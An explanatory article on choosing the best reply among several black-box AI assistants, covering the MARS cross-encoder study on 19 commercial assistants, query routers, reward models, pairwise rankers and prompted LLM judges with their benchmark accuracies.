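# Choosing the Best Answer Among Black-Box AI Agents

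## What does choosing among black-box agents by their answers involve?

Response selection is a way of combining AI assistants. A system sends the same question to several of them and returns the reply it rates best. It doesn't need access to the assistants' internal workings, so it can work with commercial products whose makers keep the design secret.

A weather question shows why choosing among agents by their answers is useful. In *One Agent To Rule Them All*, the study that named this task, Clarke, Peper and colleagues (2022) asked several voice assistants whether Friday would be warm in Alhambra, California. Google Assistant forecast a high of 21 and a low of 6. SoundHound's Houndify forecast a high of seventy degrees. Amazon's Alexa said it had found something on the web, then read out a sentence, credited to Wikipedia, about cities in India selected for development. Alexa's reply is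 fluent and names a source, but it does not answer the question. The other two replies agree, but one is in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit, so a program that looked for matching numbers would miss the agreement.

### The task

Here, an agent is any assistant or model that takes a query and returns a response, whether it answers directly or first runs searches and other tools. It is a black box if outsiders can see its responses but not its weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output), prompts, probabilities or design. The pool is the set of agents that receive a query, or the set of responses they return. A selector is the rule or model that chooses one response from the pool, and can be as simple as a majority vote. A judge is a language model that scores or compares responses.

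The selector receives a query Q and responses r1, r2, …, rn. It computes a score S(Q, r) for each response and returns the response with the highest score. The only inputs to S are the text of the query and the response. S doesn't use an answer key or any information about which agent wrote the response or how often that agent has been right before. For the three Alhambra replies quoted above, n is 3, and a good S gives Alexa's reply the lowest score.

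Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so a selector that scores every response too generously chooses just as well as a strict one, provided that both rank the responses the same way. The selector also returns a response even when every one in the pool is wrong, unless the designer sets a minimum score below which the system declines to reply.

Many selectors loosen the definition slightly by letting the score of one response depend on the others. In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a group of language models answers a query, and the same models then judge the responses. The system averages the marks for each response and returns the one with the highest average. Each judge reads a response alongside two others, so its mark can vary with which two they are. A majority vote goes further and scores a response purely by how many others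 match it. Both methods still use only the query and the responses.

### Choosing before the answer exists

Query routing chooses an agent before getting a response, rather than after. The router computes a score S(Q, A) for each pair of query and agent, then sends the query only to the agent with the highest score. It therefore needs information about each agent in advance. Clarke and colleagues tried two kinds: examples of queries that each agent can handle, and descriptions of the agents from their makers' product pages.

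Later routers keep more detailed records. *LatentRouter* (2026), which distributes questions about images among models that can read images, builds a profile of each model from its overall accuracy, cost, speed, results on different kinds of task, and how often it beats the other candidates. For a new query, the router also finds the most similar queries in its training data and calculates what share of them each model answered correctly. It cannot calculate this share for an agent with no record of answering those queries.

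The timing of the decision thus limits the information available. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) compares such systems by when they decide, what information they use, and how they compute the decision. It also describes the cascade, a mixed arrangement in which a smaller model answers first and the system calls a larger one only if that answer looks inadequate. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds methods that combine models while they are still writing. Most of these merge the models' probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), so they can't be used with agents that return only finished text.

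A router that had learned that Alexa is usually good at weather could have sent it the Alhambra query, and the user would have received an answer about Indian cities. A selector takes the agents' answers as input, so it could have rejected that one. But it requires calling every agent in the pool and waiting for the slowest.

### Why the agents are black boxes

Companies sell most agents as services and keep their designs private. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found 23 fully closed. The makers of the other seven publish the framework, the code that connects a model to its tools and instructions, but not necessarily the model itself.

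A customer reaches a closed agent through an app or an application programming interface (API), which carries queries in and responses out. The agent may include standing instructions from the provider, safety filters, search tools and another router that divides queries among several models. Providers can change any of these without telling anyone. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title as the term for changes that materially affect what users get but that the provider does not publicly disclose.

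An agent can change while its name stays the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in its API for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten releases. DeepSeek recorded those releases, but none of the nine API providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering a call is the one described in its safety evaluations.

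*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for changes in hosted models by querying 189 API endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, every hour for more than four months. Its statistical test flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints. Of these, 34 involved models whose weights anyone can download, which suggests that a published model can still change when a company hosts it. The changes are unconfirmed, and two of the providers that the researchers contacted, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details. Even so, they are a concern for routers, whose records may describe an agent that has since changed.

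Token probabilities are the best-known signal missing from black-box agents. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one, and low probabilities can indicate that it is guessing. Access to these probabilities has narrowed. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, and Google's Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step. GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. A selector that depended on probabilities therefore could not compare agents from all three companies. A selector can still use any confidence that an agent expresses in words, since that is part of the response.

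These limits apply only to the agents. Whoever runs the system can train a selector from scratch, or use an open model as the judge and read its probabilities.

### Several agents or several samples

A pool can also come from a single model. Because the choice of each token is partly random, asking a model the same question eight times can yield eight different responses. The selector still has a query and a set of texts, and must return the best one. Much of the evidence about selectors comes from this setting, where researchers can generate as many candidates as they like under fixed conditions. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, ran the small model GPT-5.4 nano eight times on each task in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks. At least one of the eight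 attempts was correct for 79.0% of them, and the selector brought the system's score to 76.4%.

Unlike samples from one model, which differ by chance, agents can differ in their training, their tools and the facts they can reach. Clarke and colleagues also asked their assistants how many miles the car could go before running out of gas. Adasa, Ford's in-car assistant, used the car's fuel economy and answered about 532. Alexa and Google Assistant read out general remarks from websites about how far cars can go. A hundred more samples from Alexa would hardly have helped, because Alexa had no reading from the fuel tank. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call such cases blind spots, where a model has no chance of producing a correct answer, so neither extra samples nor a better selector will supply one.

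Agents with different names may still run on closely related models. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Even separately built models tend to get the same questions wrong more often than chance would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at cases where two models both missed a question with three wrong options. If the models had picked among those options at random, they would have chosen the same one a third of the time. They did so substantially more often, especially when they came from the same company or were both accurate.

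Some of the apparent benefit of variety comes only from extra tries. In *More Programs or More Rolls?*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) kept one model fixed and compared two pools on 386 mathematics problems. One pool held nine programs that call the model in different ways, such as checking a draft or voting among samples. The other held nine identical copies of the simplest program. Every program ran three times on every problem. Among the identical copies, picking the most successful one for each problem after the fact scored 2.16 percentage points higher than the best single copy, even though the copies differed only by luck.

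The varied programs did differ from one another in repeatable ways, mostly for the worse. On 100 problems, at least one of them lost to the simple program in all three runs. On only one problem did one of them win in all three, and that depended on how the researchers extracted the final answer. After 27 runs per problem, each pool contained a correct answer to the same share of problems, 98.70%. The result covers one model and one subject, and it is weak evidence about agents like Adasa that hold information of their own. It does mean that a fair trial of a mixed pool should compare it with the same number of attempts by one good member.

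### The oracle

An oracle is an imaginary selector that picks a correct response whenever the pool contains one. Nobody can deploy an oracle, because it would need the answer key, but researchers who have the key can calculate its accuracy by counting the questions for which at least one response is right. An invented example with three agents and five questions shows how this accuracy relates to the other figures.

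| Question | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Oracle | A fallible selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | right | picks A: right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | right | picks C: right |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | right | picks B: wrong |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong | right | picks B: right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | picks A: wrong |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% | 20% | 80% | 60% |

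The oracle gap is the oracle's accuracy minus that of some reference. Relative to the best single agent, A, the gap is 20 points, all from question 4, which A gets wrong and B gets right. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) works out the general rule for two models. The selector corrects A's mistake on question 4 but replaces A's correct answer on question 3 with a wrong one from B. It therefore has the same accuracy as A but uses three times as many calls.

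Selecting among several models' answers can give worse results than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote among all 15 scored only 84.3%, because models that failed a question usually chose the same wrong option.

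Luck also inflates oracle figures for large pools. If 15 agents guessed independently and at random on questions with four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The oracle would get credit for each of those questions, but a real selector would have no way to identify the correct guess from the responses.

The result also depends on the reference from which the gap to the oracle is measured. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) uses the best single model, whereas Sunkaraneni and colleagues use a single attempt by the same model that produced the samples. In a test of three models in *Wavering Oracles* (2026), the most common answer was right 73.7% of the time, a selector 79.7% and the oracle 90.3%. The selector also used estimates of each model's reliability by subject, the kind of record that a router needs. It closed 36% of the gap between the most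 common answer and the oracle. However, the best single model scored 78.8%, and the selector closed only about 8% of the gap between that model and the oracle (0.9 of 11.5 points).

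## What happened when it was tried on 19 commercial assistants?

Clarke and colleagues tested response selection on assistants whose workings they could not inspect. Earlier dialogue systems also chose among replies from several programs, but their developers had usually built those programs and knew what each could do.

### Earlier dialogue systems

Alana was a chatbot from Heriot-Watt University that competed for the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for university teams. At each turn, it collected candidate replies from a group of smaller bots. The first version chose among them with a ranker that Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2017) trained on user feedback. The second, which Cercas Curry, Papaioannou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Alana v2*, used a fixed priority list instead. The profanity bot came first, then the bots for facts and jokes, the weather and Alana's own personality.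 Bots that drew on Reddit, the news and Wikipedia were lower on the list. Alana normally used the reply from the highest-priority bot that had produced one, regardless of the reply's content.

That rule let through some poor replies, so the team trained a separate classifier to catch unsuitable replies from the Wikipedia bot, and planned to bring back a trained ranker. Clarke and colleagues objected that someone has to know every bot well to write such a list, and then has to maintain it.

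In *Weakly-Supervised Neural Response Selection from an Ensemble of Task-Specialised Dialogue Agents*, Saeed, Mai and colleagues (2020) describe a selector that needed no such knowledge. It chose among seven agents that chatted in Japanese, using only the text of the conversation and the replies. They trained it on about 40,000 exchanges from an existing collection by comparing the agents' replies with the one human-written reply in each exchange, so nobody had to rate the agents' replies.

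Human evaluators accepted the best version's choice 65.4% of the time, compared with 39.7% for picking the reply closest in meaning to the query. Nearly all of the gain depended on the two preceding utterances, since the same version scored only 40.2% without them. The test was easier than real use because, when the evaluators accepted none of the agents' replies, the researchers added the human-written reply to the candidates and counted it as the right choice.

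*MUAHAH* (Llansol, Santos and colleagues, 2021) presents a platform that lets developers plug in new agents and voting rules. One demonstration shows how a majority vote can fail. Three agents that took their replies from film subtitles were asked "When does summer start?" Two of them answered "As soon as you and the rain disappear", so that reply won.

Voting did better on questions about doing business in Portugal, where three agents had to match a reworded question to the right entry in a list of 855. On 168 rewordings, the best single agent succeeded 67.9% of the time and a majority vote 74.4%. A Borda count, which gives each entry more points the higher an agent ranks it, reached 72.6%. On another 816 rewordings, the Borda count did best, at 63.0%, against 61.2% for the majority vote and 56.7% for the best agent. These agents could agree exactly because they all searched the same list,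 whereas commercial assistants word their replies differently even when they agree, as the two Alhambra forecasts did.

### The assistants and the test questions

Clarke and colleagues, whose work Ford sponsored, assembled 19 commercially deployed agents. The four largest were Alexa, Google Assistant, Houndify and Adasa. The other 15 were mostly specialists, including agents for recipes, hotels, sports, banking, a coffee shop and Covid-19.

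The 2022 scores describe an earlier generation of assistants. Google began removing Google Assistant from Android phones in favour of its Gemini model in September 2026 (Simons, 2026, *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*). The old assistant remains for now in cars with Google's software built in, according to The Decoder's *Google will shut down Google Assistant starting September 2026*. Alexa+, Amazon's successor to Alexa, runs on a new large language model (Quintet, 2026, *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians*).

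To build the test, the researchers listed the skills that the agents' makers advertised and paid crowd workers to write questions requiring those skills. After checking by hand, they had 5,550 questions in 37 domains, such as weather, directions and flight information, with 100 questions for training and 50 for testing in each domain. They put every question to all 19 agents, which produced 105,450 question-response pairs.

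For each question, five workers then marked the responses that answered it best. A response counted as correct if at least three of the five chose it, so a question could have several correct answers or none.

### How MARS scores a response

The researchers named their selector MARS, for Multi Agent Response Selection. It is a cross-encoder, a model that processes the question and a response together as one text. MARS feeds this text to a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The transformer's self-attention mechanism lets the representation of each word depend on all the others, so the words of the response affect how the network represents the question, and vice versa. The network condenses the result into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the pair, and a final layer turns this vector into the score S(Q, r), which lies between 0 and 1. MARS repeats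 this process for each response.

MARS learned from both correct and incorrect responses. Training adjusted the network to reduce its cross-entropy loss, a penalty for scores that differ from the workers' labels. In the usual form of this loss, a correct response with score s adds −ln(s) to the total, and an incorrect one adds −ln(1 − s). A correct response adds about 0.11 if its score is 0.9, but 2.3 if its score is 0.1. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss, so training pushes the scores of correct and incorrect responses apart.

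Most of the rival selectors were bi-encoders, which convert the question and the response into separate vectors and then calculate how close the two vectors are. Many such models learn to place sentences with similar meanings near each other, but similarity is a poor guide to whether a reply is useful. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the day's weather in Santa Clara and is told that weather information is currently unavailable. The reply is on topic, so its vector lies close to that of the question, but it doesn't answer the question. A cross-encoder trained on labelled replies can learn to give this pair a low score.

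Bi-encoders are popular in search because they can encode millions of documents in advance and compare each new query with the stored vectors. That advantage mostly disappears here because the agents don't respond until the user asks a question. With 19 agents, a cross-encoder processes 19 question-response pairs, while a bi-encoder processes 19 responses and one question. Clarke and colleagues considered the cross-encoder practical even for a commercial service.

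### The results

Accuracy in this test is the share of questions for which a method returned a correct response or, for a router, chose an agent that had given one. The researchers ran the comparison with the four largest agents and then with all 19. They called the system, which puts all the agents behind one interface, One For All.

| Method | 4 agents | 19 agents |
|---|---|---|
| MARS | 79.70% | 83.55% |
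| Best bi-encoder, ranking responses | 75.49% | 71.66% |
| Keyword matching, ranking responses | 51.07% | 59.94% |
| Best router trained on example queries | 69.03% | 61.88% |
| Best router using agent descriptions | 47.84% | 43.59% |
| Google Assistant alone | 51.79% | 48.06% |
| Alexa alone | 49.37% | 44.09% |
| Houndify alone | 34.82% | 32.04% |
| Adasa alone | 4.12% | 3.45% |

MARS beat every other method in both tests. The best router used RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers trained to predict which agents would answer a given query correctly. With 19 agents, this router scored almost 22 points lower than MARS.

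Routing by product descriptions did worse than sending every query to Google Assistant. These routers compared the query with each sentence of an agent's description and kept the best match. The descriptions were a poor guide to ability. In the four-agent test, a version that matched keywords sent 57.81% of the queries to Adasa, although Adasa correctly answered only 4.12% of all scored questions.

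The routers also did poorly where several agents covered the same subject, or where one agent could handle only some versions of a question. Alexa was generally good at weather but failed when a user asked about humidity. Both Alexa and Houndify could answer ordinary questions about age, but only Houndify could work out how old someone born on March 29, 1967 would be on September 28, 1995. A router whose only information is that both agents are good with ages has no basis for choosing between them.

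In the test with 19 agents, the gap between MARS and the routers varied widely across the eight domains for which Clarke and colleagues published results.

| Domain | MARS | Router trained on examples | Router using descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 100% | 82% | 79% |
| Travel suggestions | 97% | 57% | 33% |
| Weather | 88% | 67% | 45% |
| Flight information | 83% | 70% | 61% |
| Date | 82% | 56% | 47% |
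| Time | 81% | 76% | 54% |
| Restaurant suggestions | 79% | 68% | 50% |
| Directions | 78% | 44% | 29% |

MARS led the better router by 40 points on travel suggestions and 34 on directions, which the researchers describe as heavily split among the agents. It led by only 5 on questions about the time. Each figure is based on at most 50 questions, so small differences between domains mean little.

The results don't show how much of MARS's advantage comes from reading the question and response together. Clarke and colleagues credit this design, but MARS was also the only response selector they trained on labelled replies from these agents. The best bi-encoder was a ready-made model for matching questions with answers. Training it on the same labels would have shown how much of the 12-point gap came from the design rather than the data.

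### What the accuracy figures leave out

The test set had 1,850 questions, but the researchers scored only the 1,186 for which at least one response had won three votes, so an oracle would score 100%. MARS was right on about 991 questions, which is 83.55% of those scored but about 54% of the full set. Measured against the full set, Google Assistant falls from 48.06% to about 31%, and MARS's lead shrinks from 35 points to 23.

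The 54% figure counts every response to the other 664 questions as a failure, which may be too harsh, since some of those questions may have had a usable answer that the workers could not agree on. Leaving these questions out is reasonable for measuring the selector alone, but a user would still have asked them.

The mix of questions also favours a large pool. The researchers drew the domains from the agents' skills and included the same number of questions from each, regardless of how often people ask about that domain. A household that mostly asks about the weather and the time would gain less from a banking agent than this test suggests.

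The two columns of the main results table are not directly comparable either. As the pool grows from 4 agents to 19, MARS's score rises from 79.70% to 83.55%, while Google Assistant's falls from 51.79% to 48.06%. Adding agents to the pool should not make Google's answers worse. The most likely explanation is that the larger test includes extra questions that only the 15 additional agents could answer. These may be easy for a selector, because a correct reply from the banking agent stands out when all the other agents have said they can't help.

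Extra questions cannot fully explain why the four original agents' scores fell. If they were the only change, each agent would have had the same number of correct answers as before, out of a larger total, and all four scores would have fallen by the same proportion. But Google's fell by 7%, Houndify's by 8%, Alexa's by 11% and Adasa's by 16%. Some of the labels for correct responses seem to have changed too. The rise of almost four points is therefore weak evidence that MARS itself works better with more agents, and whether agents can join or leave the pool freely is a separate question.

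Two statements in the study's text do not match its tables. Clarke and colleagues write that MARS outperforms Google Assistant by 32%, but with 19 agents the difference is 35.5 percentage points. The smaller figure equals MARS's score in the 19-agent test minus Google's score in the four-agent test. They also describe MARS as the only approach whose performance did not fall as the pool grew, but the score for keyword matching of responses rose by almost nine points, more than MARS's did, although keyword matching remained far less accurate.

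None of these problems overturns the main finding. The selectors and routers within each column were tested on the same questions, and MARS came first in both columns. It led the best bi-encoder by about 4 points with four agents and by about 12 points with 19 agents.

### Automatic selection or the user's own choice

In *One Agent Too Many*, Clarke, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) compared automatic selection with letting people choose an assistant themselves, using Alexa, Google Assistant, Houndify and a rebuilt version of Adasa. In one prototype, again called One For All, users asked a question aloud and heard the response the system ranked highest. In the other, Agent Select, they first clicked on the assistant they wanted.

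This version of One For All converted the question and each response into vectors and returned the response whose vector was nearest to the question's. It did not use MARS and was not trained on the agents' replies. This kind of similarity measure had proved inadequate in the earlier study.

The researchers first compared One For All's choices with those of crowd workers on 320 questions, half of them about cars. For each question, five workers each picked the best response without knowing which agent had given it. They did not have to look up whether the answers were true. The best version of One For All chose the same response as the majority for 70% of the questions. Adasa alone matched the majority for 50%, Google for 21%, Houndify for 18% and Alexa for 11%.

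Adasa scored high because many of the questions were about cars. On those, it gave the preferred response 99% of the time, while One For All chose the preferred response only 78% of the time. Automatic selection therefore did worse than Adasa alone in the setting that interested Ford, the study's sponsor. On restaurant questions, Houndify alone also did slightly better than One For All, by 60% to 55%.

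Some of the mistakes on car questions involved abbreviations. When a user asked for an explanation of LKA, Adasa described the car's lane-keeping system, but One For All returned Houndify's "Didn't get that". The researchers suspected that the language model did not recognise the abbreviation and that Adasa's long reply looked less similar to the short question.

Matching the majority's favourite is a strict standard, because several responses may be good enough. Other workers rated the responses from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "acceptable". They gave at least a 3 to 87.19% of One For All's choices and 87.92% of the responses that people had picked.

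For the user study, the researchers recruited 19 people through a computer science department. Each participant tried both prototypes, asking at least one question in each of ten domains, and reported whether each reply was correct. They could pick questions from a list or make up their own. After each prototype, they filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, and rated five statements from 1 to 10.

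One For All scored higher than Agent Select on every measure. Its average usability score was 86, compared with 56, and participants judged 71% of its replies correct, compared with 57%. They rated the usefulness of having the system choose at 7.68 out of 10 and of choosing for themselves at 4.5. They gave 9.16 to the statement that a single unified assistant made the experience more pleasant. One participant found choosing hard because they did not know what each assistant could do.

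The preference is clear, but the study's design probably exaggerated it. Participants used One For All first and Agent Select second, and there is no mention of reversing the order for half of them. Fatigue or comparison with One For All could have lowered Agent Select's ratings. Agent Select also required an extra click for every question. Participants chose their own questions, so the two prototypes answered different ones, which makes the 14-point difference in accuracy hard to interpret.

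The participants also had little experience to guide their choices. The researchers introduced the four assistants and gave people time to try them, but nobody had known Adasa beforehand and only one person had known Houndify. A driver who had used Adasa for a year would probably have known to ask it about the car.

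## How does a selector judge an answer?

MARS learned its scores from crowd workers' labels on replies from the same 19 agents. Few organisations have such labels for the agents they want to combine, so most current selectors use either a model trained on people's general preferences or a language model with written instructions.

A scorer can read one response at a time, two, or the whole pool, and it may also receive evidence such as a source document. It can be a general language model that judges from a prompt alone, a language model fine-tuned to write judgments, or a model trained to output only a number. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of scorers on legal answers, includes all of these. A general model requires no data collection, but *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that a trained scorer can be more accurate and cheaper to run if it has enough examples from the same field.

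### Reward models

A reward model is a language model converted to output a score. Its developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that turns the model's final internal state into a single number, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). Like MARS, a reward model reads a query and one response together. Reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

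The training data are comparisons. For each query, a person or another model marks one of two responses as better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into the probability that response 1 wins:

P(r1 beats r2) = e^S(Q, r1) / (e^S(Q, r1) + e^S(Q, r2)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S(Q, r1) − S(Q, r2)))

Suppose the model scores one response 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which the formula converts to an 82% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. As with MARS, the training penalty is a negative logarithm, here of the probability assigned to the response the labeller chose. The penalty is 0.20 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring response and 1.70 if the labeller chose the other.

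Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality. A selector can still rank the responses to one query, but a minimum score is hard to set because training doesn't fix the score at which a response becomes acceptable.

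The labels also record preference, which can differ from correctness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeller may choose a longer response because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), if most of the preferred responses in the data are detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant.

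*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents some of the strongest open reward models. Its developers collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million after people and language models checked them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether scorers can find the one good response among four, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A Skywork model with 8 billion parameters had the best average over six subjects, 84.1%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used as a judge, at 79.5%. Gemini did better on mathematics, scoring 89.8% to Skywork's 77.6%.

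*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) later exposed the weakness for style, using pairs in which the worse response was written more elaborately. Another Skywork model of the same size chose the better response 70.6% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so 90.1% of the time.

### LLM-Blender's pairwise ranker

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argued in *LLM-Blender* that scoring responses separately can miss small differences between them. Their ranker, PairRanker, reads the query and two responses together and estimates how strongly to prefer one over the other.

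PairRanker trained on 100,000 instructions from a set of 110,000. Eleven open models of the time, including Vicuna, Alpaca and Open Assistant, answered every instruction in the set. The training comparisons came from BARTScore, an automatic measure of how close each response was to a reference answer, and not from human judges. ChatGPT or GPT-4 had written about 93% of the reference answers, so PairRanker mostly learned which responses resembled those of a stronger model.

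With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 55 for 11 models. PairRanker's output could change with the order of the two responses, so the full method ran every pair in both orders, which took 110 calls.

ChatGPT compared and ranked the responses to 5,000 test instructions. PairRanker's choices had an average rank of 3.20, where 1 is best. Open Assistant, the best single model, averaged 3.90, and a random choice averaged 6.14. The best competing method that scored responses one at a time averaged 3.50, which supports comparing responses directly.

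Oddly, PairRanker's choice was at least as good as Vicuna's response on 54.76% of the instructions, while Open Assistant alone managed this on 62.78%, a difference the average does not show. All of these figures depend on ChatGPT's verdicts because a large human evaluation was too expensive.

PairRanker has become less useful as responses have improved. Li and colleagues tested its released version, PairRM, on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs in which one response answers a difficult question correctly and the other does not. PairRM picked the correct response 54.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

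### Prompted judges

A prompted judge is a general language model that receives the query, one or more responses and a set of criteria. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) includes a typical set, under which the judge should put correctness first, then the query's explicit instructions, then helpfulness. The judge should give no credit for length, formatting or a confident tone alone, and should ignore any instructions inside the responses.

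The judge can score each response separately, compare two at a time, or choose from the whole list. The number of calls varies enormously.

| Form of judging | Calls for n responses | n = 4 | n = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | n | 4 | 19 |
| Every pair, one order | n(n − 1)/2 | 6 | 171 |
| Every pair, both orders | n(n − 1) | 12 | 342 |
| Knockout, one order | n − 1 | 3 | 18 |
| Knockout, both orders | 2(n − 1) | 6 | 36 |
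| Whole list at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Judging each pair twice, with the order swapped, guards against judges that favour a position, but it doubles the number of calls. Judging all the responses as a list takes one call, but the prompt grows with the number of responses.

Scoring each answer separately takes little compute and avoids any effect from the order of the answers, but a coarse scale produces ties. When Subramanian asked judges to rate 16 responses to each query from 1 to 6, an average of between 10 and 15 responses shared the top score. A 1–100 scale reduced that to between two and four. With no change to the model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 went from ranking a correct response first 67.3% of the time to about 91%.

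A selector can also score a single response with a checklist. Subramanian used six general yes/no questions, such as whether every factual claim is correct, and had a small model write three to six more for each query without solving it. Checklists raised the accuracy of four weaker judges by 8 to 17 points on a test of instruction-following, but the stronger judges gained little or nothing.

### Turning verdicts into a winner

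Pairwise judging produces a table of verdicts, and the selector needs a rule for choosing one response from it. Jiang and colleagues tried three rules. The first counts wins. The second adds up the margins, so that a clear win counts for more than a narrow one. The third is a knockout, which keeps a current winner and compares it with each remaining response in turn. It needs the fewest comparisons, n − 1 for n responses. Adding margins worked best in their tests, but the knockout did well for so few comparisons.

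The rules can disagree when the verdicts form a cycle, such as when a judge prefers A to B by a margin of 2.0, B to C by 0.5, and C to A by 0.3.

- Counting wins gives a three-way tie, because each response has won once.
- Adding margins gives A 1.7, C −0.2 and B −1.5, so A wins.
- In a knockout, the response that enters last wins. If A meets B first, A goes through and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B goes through and then loses to A.

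Jiang and colleagues shuffled the responses before a knockout tournament, which stops any agent from always entering last but makes the result depend on the random order. A reward model cannot produce a cycle because it gives each response a single score, and scores can always be ranked.

### A complete system with seven models

SemEval is an annual set of language-processing competitions. One task in 2026 gave systems a conversation and some reference passages and asked them to answer the user's latest question using only those passages. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that placed first among 26 teams. It chose among the responses of seven models.

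Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GLM-4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B received a prompt with five rules, including using only the supplied documents and staying close to their wording. Gemini had drafted the prompt from sample conversations. A later draft that encouraged the models to be as helpful as possible cut the validation score from 0.757 to 0.648, mostly because the models stopped declining questions that had no answer in the documents. The other three models, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Qwen2.5 32B and the team's own small model Meno-Lite, received a simpler prompt with four worked examples.

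GPT-4o-mini then scored each response from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, meaning whether the passages supported all of its claims. The system returned the response with the highest score and broke ties with results from validation data. When a question came with no passages, it ignored the models and returned "I don't have an answer."

The official score combined similarity to a reference answer, a language model's rating and faithfulness. The system scored 0.783, while the best single model (GLM-4.6) scored 0.748 and the organisers' best baseline scored 0.639. But all 97 unanswerable questions in the test had empty passages, so the fixed reply earned full marks on every one. The team itself criticised this shortcut. Its further tests, which use an unadjusted version of the score, show what the judge contributed elsewhere.

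| Method | 285 answerable questions | 78 ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chooses among seven models | 0.785 | 0.367 |
| Random choice among the seven | 0.760 | 0.348 |
| GLM-4.6 alone, with worked examples | 0.782 | 0.381 |

The judge was clearly better than chance, but barely better than one good model with a good prompt. Bondarenko and colleagues take the 0.003 lead on answerable questions as proof that the system did not depend on the shortcut, but a difference that small on 285 questions is weak evidence.

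The judge also made little use of the variety in the pool. It chose Gemini's response for about 86% of the fully or partly answerable questions and GLM-4.6's only 12 times, although GLM-4.6 had the best official score of any single model. Faithfulness was also too narrow a criterion. For example, a user who asked when "the season" of *Grey's Anatomy* premiered got the dates of several seasons. The passages supported every date, but the right reply was to ask which season the user meant.

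The team also overestimated its system's score. It measured 0.819 when GPT-4o-mini both chose the responses and rated their faithfulness, but the official score was 0.783.

### How accurate judges are now

JudgeBench measures judging more directly, because the correct response in each pair is known. Its main set has 350 pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. These scores are from tests published between September and November 2026.

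| Judge | Type | Accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | language model | 94.7% | Subramanian |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | language model | 93.1% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | language model | 93.1% | Subramanian |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | language model | 88.9% | Li and colleagues |
| d1-ultra | decision model | 84.6% | Subramanian |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | language model | 84.4% | Subramanian |
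| Jev 1.14 | decision model | 82.3% | Subramanian |
| GPT-4.1 | language model | 71.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | reward model | 71.1% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | language model | 70.1% | Subramanian |
| PairRM | pairwise ranker | 54.3% | Li and colleagues |

The two studies used slightly different procedures, so differences of a point or two between their results mean little. Accuracy on the benchmark's pairs also overstates how well a selector would do when choosing from a larger pool. If a judge is right on 90% of pairs and its errors are independent, a correct response that has to beat five wrong ones in a knockout will win only 59% of the time.

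Decision models, the newest type in the table, return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text, which makes them fast and cheap. Li and colleagues measured an earlier version of Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, at $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and a median of 0.15 seconds each. GPT-6 cost $12.18 per 1,000 and took 1.89 seconds.

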